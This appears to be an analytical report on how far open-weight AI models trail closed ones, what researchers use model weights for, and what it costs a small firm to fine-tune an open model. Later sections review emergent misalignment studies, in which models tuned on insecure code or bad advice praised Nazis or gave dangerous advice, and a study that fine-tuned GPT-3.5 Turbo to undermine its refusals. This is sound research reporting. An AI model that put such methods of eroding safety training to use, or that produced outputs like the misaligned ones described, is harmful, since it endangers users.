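The change from three months to four doesn't show that open-weight models are falling further behind, because Epoch used different periods and methods for the two estimates, and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval. Index points from different dates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. In October 2025 it described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the September 2026 scores those two models are 3 points apart.

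*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate of the general lag, but Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026 allow a rough update. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and scores 152.0. A closed model had first passed that level seven months earlier, and the best closed model of June, Claude Fable 5, was 10.5 points ahead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores 157.3. Closed models had first passed that level in March, 4.4 months earlier, and the gap to Fable 5 fell to 5.2 points. These lags use central scores and do not allow for ties, so they are comparable to Epoch's six-month estimate rather than its four-month one.

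One open-weight release halved the lag, but a new closed model could double it again. Release-day figures also slightly understate the lag, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Without a successor, Kimi K3 would have been about six months behind by 1 September.

### The same models on other tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that also combines several evaluations. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes each record-setting open-weight model and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on that index. In June 2026 it matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was seven months behind, and GPT-5.4 scores 4.5 points higher than it, with 90% intervals that don't overlap. So the choice of index alone can double a single model's measured lag.

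Later that summer Kimi K3 and Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61. Epoch had not rated GLM-5.3 by 1 September.

The open-weight models do even better in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It combines four recent benchmarks of work that models do as agents, such as software engineering and online research. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 may even beat Fable 5, which is 5 points ahead of it on the ECI. But Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because they think benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

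A developer can prepare a model for a public benchmark much more easily than for one whose problems are secret. *How far behind are open models?* measures the gap separately on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. By 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

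This is the best evidence that public scores overstate open-weight models' capability, but the gap measured on private tests may be too large. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the test problems secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had some exposure to supposedly private tests. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it funded, which could have raised its scores. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also made many of the decisions about which data to include in the analysis, though the human authors overruled some of them.

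Open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months on Epoch's furniture-assembly test, which asks models questions about 60 photographs of three partly built pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score on the test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch also puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months. A customer who needs a model to interpret images may face a bigger obstacle than the average lag suggests, because Z.ai's flagship GLM models have handled only text.

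Analysts disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap falls from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues find that catching up takes half as long in each new era of AI development as in the one before, but they count from the first closed model of each era and have only one or two cases per era. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) says the gap is holding at about six months and expects six to nine months. An Artificial Analysis curve changed noticeably when *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew it using the ECI. Because these analyses disagree about the same two years, none of the trends is well established.

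### What lies behind the gap

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates, still has doubts about their scores. He thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit than the abilities that matter commercially, and that averaging them can hide a serious weakness in one area. He expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where there is plenty of public data and a program can check the answers. In *GLM-5.3*, a later post in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. He doesn't think this makes GLM-5.3's scores fake, but he suspects that the model is good at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals.

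Closed developers also have models they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best models in existence than behind the best ones on sale. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The unreleased models make little difference to the billing firm, because its competitors can't buy them either, but a closed developer can widen the gap at short notice by releasing one.

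Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output) is a common explanation for how open-weight developers keep up on smaller budgets. In February Lambert thought it probably accounted for a large part of their progress, though less so as reinforcement learning became more important. By the time of GLM-5.3 he no longer considered it the major factor. Z.ai had made that model by training GLM-5.2's base model for longer on more varied tasks, which is hard to do by copying answers. If open-weight developers depended mainly on distillation, they would always have to wait for a closed model to copy, and closed developers could slow them down and widen the small gap by making their models' output harder to collect.

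Even if measured perfectly, a lag of 4.4 months means only that Kimi K3 was about as good in July as the best closed model had been in March. A customer can't tell from it how much closed models had improved since then, or when an open-weight model will match today's best. A firm whose task was already within reach in March can ignore the later progress, but one whose rivals use the newest closed model needs to know how far open-weight models trail that model on its own task.

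### Where tuning would start

All these indexes rate models without the customer's fine-tuning, but an excluded customer wants to compare tuned models. The ratings still show which model would be the stronger starting point for tuning. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Weights | Who could tune it | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | Anyone with enough hardware | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
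| GLM-5.2 | Open | Anyone with enough hardware | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Selected customers | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| o4-mini | Closed | OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers | 146.4 | 144.2–147.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Google's customers | 145.8 | 144.1–147.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | Anyone with modest hardware | 142.4 | 139.1–144.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers | 137.5 | 134.7–139.0 |
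| gpt-oss-20b | Open | Anyone with modest hardware | 136.8 | 127.5–139.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Anyone with moderate hardware | 127.4 | 122.7–129.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | Amazon's customers | 117.5 | 110.5–120.7 |

Kimi K3 is 20 points ahead of GPT-4.1, the same gap as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It is 11 points ahead of o4-mini and 7 ahead of GPT-5.

Open-weight models have already passed some of these closed models. DeepSeek R1 came out three months before GPT-4.1 and scored higher. That comparison is a little unfair because R1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't, but by July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that answers directly also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched o4-mini in December 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in April 2026.

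Kimi K3's lead may partly reflect tuning to benchmarks. Open-weight models trail by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones, which is worth nearly 5 points at 14 points a year. Subtracting 5 points from Kimi K3's score is a crude correction, since the ECI already includes some private tests. Kimi K3 would still be about 15 points ahead of GPT-4.1 and 6 ahead of o4-mini, but only about 2 ahead of GPT-5, which is too little to rely on. Customers who are refused the models that OpenAI used to let the public fine-tune can therefore start from a stronger open-weight model, if they can handle one that large.

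Many small firms can't tune the largest open-weight models. Lambert puts GLM-5.3 at about 750 billion parameters, a third of Kimi K3's size. Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and would be easier for a small firm to tune, is 5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 but 4 behind o4-mini. With the same correction, Gemma 4 would be about level with GPT-4.1. The managed services offer weaker models still. After October 2026, Microsoft won't tune the best open-weight models for new customers. Of those it will tune, gpt-oss-20b is roughly level with GPT-4.1, and Llama 3.3 70B is 10 points behind it.

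The comparison reverses for anyone allowed to tune a current closed model. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 161.1, Claude Opus 5 has 161.6 and Claude Fable 5 has 162.5. If OpenAI let a chosen company tune GPT-5.6 Sol, that company would start nearly 4 points ahead of a competitor using Kimi K3, or more than 8 after the correction for benchmark tuning. Refusal would then harm companies mainly by excluding them from private programmes, since the closed models that the public could tune are no longer the best starting point.

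### Tuned open-weight models against prompted closed ones

A customer who is refused fine-tuning can still prompt the best closed model, and closed models have improved a great deal. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. It scores 146.3 on the ECI, 15 points more than the old model and almost the same as o4-mini. This supports OpenAI's claim that many customers no longer need fine-tuning, at least for tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

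Tuning Kimi K3 is worthwhile only if it improves the model by more than Fable 5's initial lead. In Epoch's formula, each ECI point multiplies the odds of success by *e* to the power α, where α is the benchmark's slope. Fable 5's lead of 5.2 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 2.9 on one with ARC-AGI's. Makora's training multiplied GPT-5's odds of writing a correct kernel by 4.3, and an equal gain for Kimi K3 would overcome its disadvantage in either case. A rise from 80% to 85%, closer to what some of OpenAI's other showcase customers reported, multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so a firm would do slightly better to prompt Fable 5.

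That calculation uses slopes from two benchmarks and a training gain from a closed model, so it shows only how large a gain the firm would need. Open-weight models may respond less well to tuning. Lambert says first-rate methods for adapting them to specialised work are generally scarce, especially in areas that academic benchmarks don't cover. Rating the tuned model on the ECI wouldn't settle the matter, because a highly specialised model can excel in its own field and still score low.

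There is little direct evidence on tuned models. Tehrani and colleagues came close to the comparison a customer needs, but their unscored runs with smaller Qwen models are a poor guide to Kimi K3. A better study would tune a leading open-weight model and a closed one on the same examples, then test both against the best closed models, prompted but not tuned, on problems none of them had seen.

The billing firm could do part of this itself by tuning an open-weight model on all but a few hundred of its corrected records, then comparing it with the best closed model it can prompt on the records it set aside. The firm would then know which substitute to use, but not how much performance it lost by being refused, because it can't find out how well the closed model would have done after tuning.

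## What published research uses open and closed models for

University researchers often need to change a model or look inside it, and for that a weaker model with downloadable weights may be more useful than a stronger one behind an API. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed several hundred papers to find out what researchers do with each kind of model. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

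### How CSET chose the papers

Miller and colleagues started with eight families of open-weight models: GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen-1.5. They chose most of them for their download counts and leaderboard rankings on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They included the two Qwen families, which fell short on one criterion or the other, to get more Chinese models into the sample.

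For each model family, they searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for titles and abstracts that mention it, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers. They dropped papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, and kept those that needed its weights. Fine-tuning papers were harder to classify because OpenAI sells some fine-tuning through its API. They decided paper by paper whether that API could have done the same job, but couldn't tell for some papers that didn't report how much training data they had used.

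Of the 557 papers Miller and colleagues reviewed, 258 needed the weights. These are 242 different papers, because some appear under more than one family. Miller and colleagues sorted what the researchers did into seven kinds of use. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers had several uses.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | An example from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Training several models to answer chemistry questions |
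| Examination of a model's internals | 27% | Working out how a model's layers build up a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Shrinking a Mistral model from 12 to 8 billion parameters |
| Other modification | 16% | Editing layers so that a model resists attempts to get around its refusals |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Training GPT-2 on a large amount of Spanish text |
| Combination of models | 8% | Joining a language model to one that interprets chest X-rays |
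| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Running compressed models on mobile phones |

Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, usually to make it better at some subject, which is similar to the billing firm's case. In the chemistry example, researchers at Ohio State University built their own dataset and tuned several open-weight models on it. One of these beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. This is the relevant comparison for a customer who has been refused fine-tuning of closed models, but it dates from 2024, and both closed models are now far behind the best.

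### What researchers did with closed models

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 195 papers that mention GPT-4 or Claude 3, again starting from the most cited. In 129 of them, the researchers had used the model, always by prompting it and never by fine-tuning it. Miller and colleagues knew that OpenAI sold fine-tuning, so they searched for examples and found eight papers that had fine-tuned a GPT-3-family model, more often GPT-3.5 than GPT-3. Adding these gives 137 closed-model papers, or 135 without duplicates.

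Some of the contrast between the two samples comes from how CSET built them. It excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model but kept those that only prompted a closed one, so the open-model sample was bound to look more varied. This doesn't explain the difference in fine-tuning, though. Of all 557 open-model papers CSET reviewed, including those that merely mention a model, 174 (31%) fine-tuned one, compared with 0 of 195 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.

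Researchers may have wanted to tune GPT-4 despite that zero. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to public fine-tuning only in August 2024, and the sampled papers stop at the end of that year, so hardly anyone had time to tune it, publish and collect citations. The authors didn't ask researchers why they chose one model over another.

Researchers who are refused fine-tuning can still do a lot by prompting. In the sampled papers, prompting alone was enough to compare the programming ability of 26 models, test whether models can accurately estimate the reliability of their own answers, and have GPT-4 produce over a million ratings and comments for training other models.

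The few researchers who did fine-tune closed models ran into limits. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the American bar exam and could adjust a few training settings, but OpenAI's documentation didn't explain enough for them to interpret what the settings did. Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of a self-driving car, but couldn't find out how long the model itself took to produce a plan, so they didn't know whether it was fast enough for a real car.

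### What weights allow that a fine-tuning API does not

An API offers only a few training methods, so researchers need a model's weights to invent new ones. In 2021, researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. More than 4,000 later papers have cited them. Meng, Xia and Chen, of the University of Virginia and Princeton, used two open-weight models to test a simpler way of training on human preferences. They could not have tested it through an API or properly compared it with competing methods. APIs can also be late to add existing methods. When OpenAI added direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, CSET was still reviewing papers, and the method was already common in its open-model sample.

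Weights also let researchers see what training has changed. One team in the sample tracked how a model's parameters changed during training to work out which examples had influenced its behaviour. Another found that a few layers in Llama-2 and Mistral models were critical to safety, and edited those layers to make the models harder to trick.

Continued pretraining gives a model more of its original kind of training, on a large body of unlabelled text, and usually updates most or all of its weights. Researchers have used it to teach Llama-2 about medicine from articles and clinical guidelines. OpenAI's API is poorly suited to this because it doesn't let customers update all the weights and limits an upload to 512 megabytes unless OpenAI agrees to more. The limit was a gigabyte when CSET began its work.

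A change like that, or the retirement of a model, can also make an experiment impossible to repeat. Researchers who keep a copy of the weights, along with their data and code, can rerun an experiment indefinitely, and so can anyone they share these with. Studying how a model's original training data shaped it also requires that data, which none of the eight families includes. Such a study would need one of the few models released with it, such as OLMo or BLOOM.

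For research on training methods, compression, hardware, or how language models work internally, the open-weight model is usually better than the service the researcher was refused. Five of the seven uses CSET lists aren't possible through a fine-tuning API, and most of the papers that involved fine-tuning or examining a model used methods the API didn't allow. These researchers lose little or nothing when they are refused, since access to the service wouldn't have let them do the work.

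### What the sample leaves out

The 67% is a share of papers that CSET selected because they needed weights, so it doesn't measure how much AI research depends on fine-tuning. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, and most of the models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. The papers therefore don't show that a university could do the same work on a model the size of Kimi K3. CSET also looked only at published research. At least one author came from a university or similar institution in 87% of the papers, and from a company in 50%, but a company that fine-tunes a model to assign billing codes has little reason to publish a paper about it.

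More seriously for the question of refusal, the study misses research that never happened. If a group gave up after being refused permission to tune GPT-4, it left no paper for CSET to find. If it switched to Llama-2 and answered a slightly different question, its paper appears in the sample as a successful use of an open-weight model. The study can therefore show that open weights support a lot of research, but not how much was lost because closed models were unavailable.

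### When the question is about one closed model

Two of the eight papers that tuned GPT-3-family models illustrate when an open-weight model is enough. In one, researchers trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither could then infer that B is A. The finding concerns language models in general, so the Llama result alone would have been good evidence for it.

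The other resembles what the university group in our example wants to do. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of examples designed to undermine its refusals, which made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Training on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its safety training. They ran tests on Llama-2 too, but those alone could not have shown what happens to GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

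Emergent misalignment is the best place to check whether results from fine-tuning an open-weight model predict what would happen to a closed one, because researchers have now run much the same experiment on many models of both kinds.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to coding, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates of misbehavior as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

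Emergent misalignment was weaker in the first open-weight models that researchers tried. Chua and colleagues, whose results Schreiber and Goldstein also report, found none after training Qwen3-32B on insecure code. Models trained on this data also sometimes gave misaligned answers that were incoherent, and it is hard to say what such answers reveal about a model.

If only OpenAI had been able to fine-tune GPT-4o, outside researchers might have taken longer to discover emergent misalignment or dismissed it as noise. A group with only Qwen3-32B and the insecure code would have concluded, correctly for that model, that fine-tuning on the code did not cause emergent misalignment.

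### Stronger effects in small open models

Later work replaced the insecure code with bad advice on subjects such as finance, partly to get rid of the incoherent answers, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, reports that Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from an open-weight model with only 14 billion parameters, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Qwen3-32B, which had shown no misalignment after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

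The 40% rate in small open models and the 20% rate in GPT-4o came from different training data as well as different models, so the gap doesn't show that small open models are more fragile. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o itself on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, every set of advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did. A rate of emergent misalignment depends on both the model and the data, so applying it to another model is guesswork.

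The misalignment rate can also change with small details of the training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B on three of Turner and colleagues' datasets, mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18%, and the paper attributes the low rates to the chat data.

Mixing in harmless data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and chat. The tuned models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when told to answer inside a Python template, which resembles the training data, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They found the same effect in the open-weight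 DeepSeek-V3.1, so here an open model would have been a good guide to the closed one.

Once researchers knew what to look for, open-weight models were also useful for investigating why harmful training makes models answer badly. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of open Qwen2.5 models as they read a set of questions, before the harmful training. From these recordings, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how badly the models would later answer each question.

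Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. They found one feature associated with the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the tuned versions behave better. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this with GPT-4o. An outside group can look for something similar in an open-weight model, but it has to rely on OpenAI's account of what is inside GPT-4o.

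### Many open models, one closed one

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the insecure code on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a result as emergent misalignment if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. The comparison is needed because any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse.

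When the whole procedure was repeated with a second random seed, GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it both times, by 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek and by 1.0 and 1.2 for Qwen. Three more showed it once, and the other seven never did. Both consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models tested, larger ones tended to be affected more (a correlation of 0.67).

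With so few large models, I would not rely much on 200 billion as a threshold. The results from bad advice also show that much smaller models can be affected.

Still, none of the models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the most common range in CSET's sample, showed the effect consistently after training on insecure code. These are the models that university groups can most easily afford, but a negative result from one of them is very weak evidence about GPT-4o.

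The same experiments show an advantage of having the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open-weight model every few steps during training and found that the misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned to write insecure code. Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. They had no such series of snapshots for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment but didn't show when in training it had appeared.

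### The same data on both kinds of model

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained two closed and two large open-weight models on the same secure and insecure code. They then asked each model Betley and colleagues' eight questions 30 times, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.

| Model | Weights | Alignment before tuning | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code | Coherence after secure code | Coherence after insecure code |
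|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

On alignment scores alone, the open-weight models are decent stand-ins for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 28 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The gap was 21 points for Qwen3-235B, 30 for Qwen3.5-397B and 52 for GPT-4.1, so either Qwen model would have been a better guide to GPT-4o than GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer.

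GPT-4o remained almost perfectly coherent, but both Qwen models became much less coherent. The judge could give a numerical alignment score to only 140 of the 240 answers from Qwen3.5-397B after it was trained on insecure code. Some of what looks like the same misalignment may instead be damage from training, although none of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

The secure-code columns show that training on secure code did no visible harm to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but lowered Qwen3-235B's alignment score by 11 points. A group that ran the experiment only on Qwen3-235B and applied the result to GPT-4o would have been wrong. Costa and Vicente's experiment is close to the university group's, except that the eight questions measure general behaviour, not refusals. The training also differed between the models. They used LoRA on the Qwen models and OpenAI's own service on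 the GPT models, where the customer can only scale a default learning rate that OpenAI chooses. They therefore can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the training.

A newcomer who wanted to find out can no longer start with GPT-4o, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft now lets new customers train it.

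## What it costs a small firm to fine-tune an open-weight model instead

The billing firm can download GLM-5.3 for nothing and still be unable to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call a model available when its developer has released it, and accessible when people have what they need to use it. They list three conditions for access:

- Resources: the user has the hardware to run and adapt the model, or the money to rent it.
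- Technical usability: the user has the skill, tools, interface and legal permission to work with it.
- Utility: the model handles the user's languages, file types and lengths of text.

By this standard, a closed model can be more accessible than an open-weight one. Customers whom OpenAI allowed to fine-tune its models needed no hardware and little expertise, because OpenAI ran the machines. A firm that downloads GLM-5.3 has to arrange the hardware and expertise itself or pay someone else to. If the firm's doctors send scanned pages, GLM-5.3 fails on utility however much the firm spends, because it reads only text.

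### How much memory training takes

The model has to fit into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run it. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.3's released files, though Z.ai advertises the model family at 744 billion. Most of the parameters take up one byte each, so the download is about 756 GB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the firm would need ten of them just to hold the model.

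Solaiman and colleagues allow about 20% extra memory for running the model, which brings the total to 907 GB, or twelve H100s. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, so eight are enough. *GLM 5.3 FP8*, the listing for a third party's copy of the model, lists the requirement as eight H200s or eight H100s, but eight H100s have only 640 GB in total. At the $32,000 apiece that Solaiman and colleagues quoted in early 2025, eight H200s cost $256,000, not including a server.

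Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, needs far more memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust the weight
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which steady the adjustments

For GLM-5.3, this comes to about 12 TB of memory, or 151 H100s. Some methods use less memory: Solaiman and colleagues give 3.25 TB for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, or 8 bytes per parameter. At that rate, GLM-5.3 would need 6 TB and 76 H100s, which is still far more than a ten-person firm could afford.

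LoRA avoids most of this memory use. The original weights don't change, so they need no gradients, averages or second copy, and can stay at one byte each. Only the small added matrices need the full 16 bytes per weight. If those matrices contain 1% as many weights as the model, they take 120 GB, and the total is 876 GB instead of 12 TB.

The table compares GLM-5.3 with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It assumes that the smaller model's frozen weights take two bytes each.

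| | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | 756 GB, 10 H100s | 54 GB, 1 H100 |
| LoRA | 876 GB, 11 H100s | 58 GB, 1 H100 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12 TB, 151 H100s | 432 GB, 6 H100s |

These are minimums, since training also needs memory for the intermediate results of each batch, and long medical notes produce a lot of them. Still, the firm could tune the smaller model on a single rented chip. LoRA on a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 22 GB, which fits on a high-end gaming card. LoRA can perform somewhat worse than full fine-tuning, as Solaiman and colleagues note, but for GLM-5.3 it is the only method a small firm could consider running itself.

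GLM-5.3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Keeping the whole model loaded is therefore the main expense, and a company that does this for many customers can spread the cost among them.

### Renting the training by the token

Several companies sell fine-tuning of open-weight models this way. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, runs a service called Tinker. The customer writes the training program and Thinking Machines runs it on its own hardware, using LoRA. The service left limited release in December 2025, when the company also added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its largest model in autumn 2026, according to Thinking Machines' *What's new*, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion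 parameters. Earlier that year, Microsoft offered nothing larger than models like gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, so a firm that looked only there would have underestimated how large a model it could tune.

Together AI, a cloud company, offers fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 but doesn't list GLM-5.3, which has the same base model. Fireworks, a similar company, charges by model size, and its top price band covers all models above 300 billion parameters. Licence conditions on large hosts may limit which future models these companies can offer.

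Suppose the billing firm has 5,000 corrected records averaging 2,000 tokens each, including the right codes. That is 10 million tokens, or 30 million over three training passes. The Tinker prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and the Together prices from Together AI's *Pricing*. The Fireworks price is for LoRA in July 2026, as reported on two vendors' blogs, Morph's (*Fireworks AI Pricing*, 2026) and Spheron's.

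| Service | Model | Price per million training tokens | Price of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $960 |
| Tinker | GLM-5.3 | $14.58 | $437 |
| Tinker | Qwen3.8-27B | $4.10 | $123 |
| Tinker | Inkling 2 Small | $1.50 | $45 |
| Together | GLM-5.2 | $40.00 | $1,200 |
| Together | Qwen3.8-27B | $1.05 | $32 |
| Fireworks | Any above 300 billion parameters | $10.00 | $300 |

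When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens. At that price, the same job would have cost $750, which is more than tuning GLM-5.3 costs on Tinker and less than tuning GLM-5.2 costs at Together. The price is two years old and GPT-4o is much weaker than GLM-5.3, so the comparison shows only that a firm can now tune some large open-weight models for less than it used to cost to tune GPT-4o.

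A small firm can save money by comparing prices across providers and models. Together charges nearly three times as much as Tinker for the big GLM model, but about a quarter as much for the small Qwen model. Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines' own model, has 22 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but costs about a third as much to train on Tinker, partly because it uses only 17 billion of them per token. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly when the model is small. He was writing for Beam, a cloud company that sells computing, but Together's lower price for Qwen also suggests that Tinker is expensive for small models.

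Few firms get a good model from the first run. Together also charges for the tokens in any test records it runs during training. Even so, twenty attempts at GLM-5.3 with different settings would cost about $8,700 on Tinker, and twenty attempts at the small Qwen model would cost about $630 at Together. Fireworks offers full fine-tuning of a model above 300 billion parameters for $20 per million tokens, or $600 for this job, so the firm would not have to supply the 151 H100s in the earlier calculation itself.

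Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model generates its own training material. A firm like Makora might have 2,000 problems and let the model try each one 16 times, at 4,000 tokens per attempt. The firm would pay to generate these 128 million tokens and again to train on them. On Tinker, one pass through the problems would cost about $3,400 with GLM-5.3 and $1,200 with Qwen3.8-27B, before charges for processing the prompts. Fireworks charges for this kind of training by the hour of accelerator time. OpenAI is closing its public reinforcement fine-tuning service, so these services may be the closest alternative left for customers outside the private programmes.

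### Who can sign up

A customer accepts Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) by clicking a button or using the service. The clauses on access and accounts require accurate account details but don't mention an identity check or a review of what the customer wants to train. The company may monitor customers' activity but doesn't have to, and it can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably thinks the customer is a security risk or is breaking its usage policy. Together sells fine-tuning from a public price list that doesn't mention an application process.

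So the main check comes after the customer has started. The billing firm could probably begin on the day a closed developer turned it down. For a firm with an ordinary commercial task, this is most of what makes a large open-weight model accessible.

### Running the tuned model

Fine-tuning an open-weight model costs a small firm much less than running it afterward. Hosts can sell access to an unmodified GLM-5.3 cheaply because thousands of customers share each copy, but only one customer uses a tuned version. Some hosts may be willing to attach the firm's LoRA matrices to a shared copy. Otherwise, the firm has to rent machines that nobody else uses.

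Suppose the firm codes 100,000 notes a month, each with 1,900 tokens of text and 100 tokens of codes. GLM-5.3 always generates reasoning before its answer, which we assume adds 1,000 tokens per note. Together AI charges $5.99 an hour for an H200 and $5.49 for an H100, each reserved for one customer.

| Option | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Tuned GLM-5.3 on eight H200s, running all month | $35,000 |
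| Tuned GLM-5.3 on eight H200s, two hours a night | $2,900 |
| Tuned Qwen3.8-27B on one H100, running all month | $4,000 |
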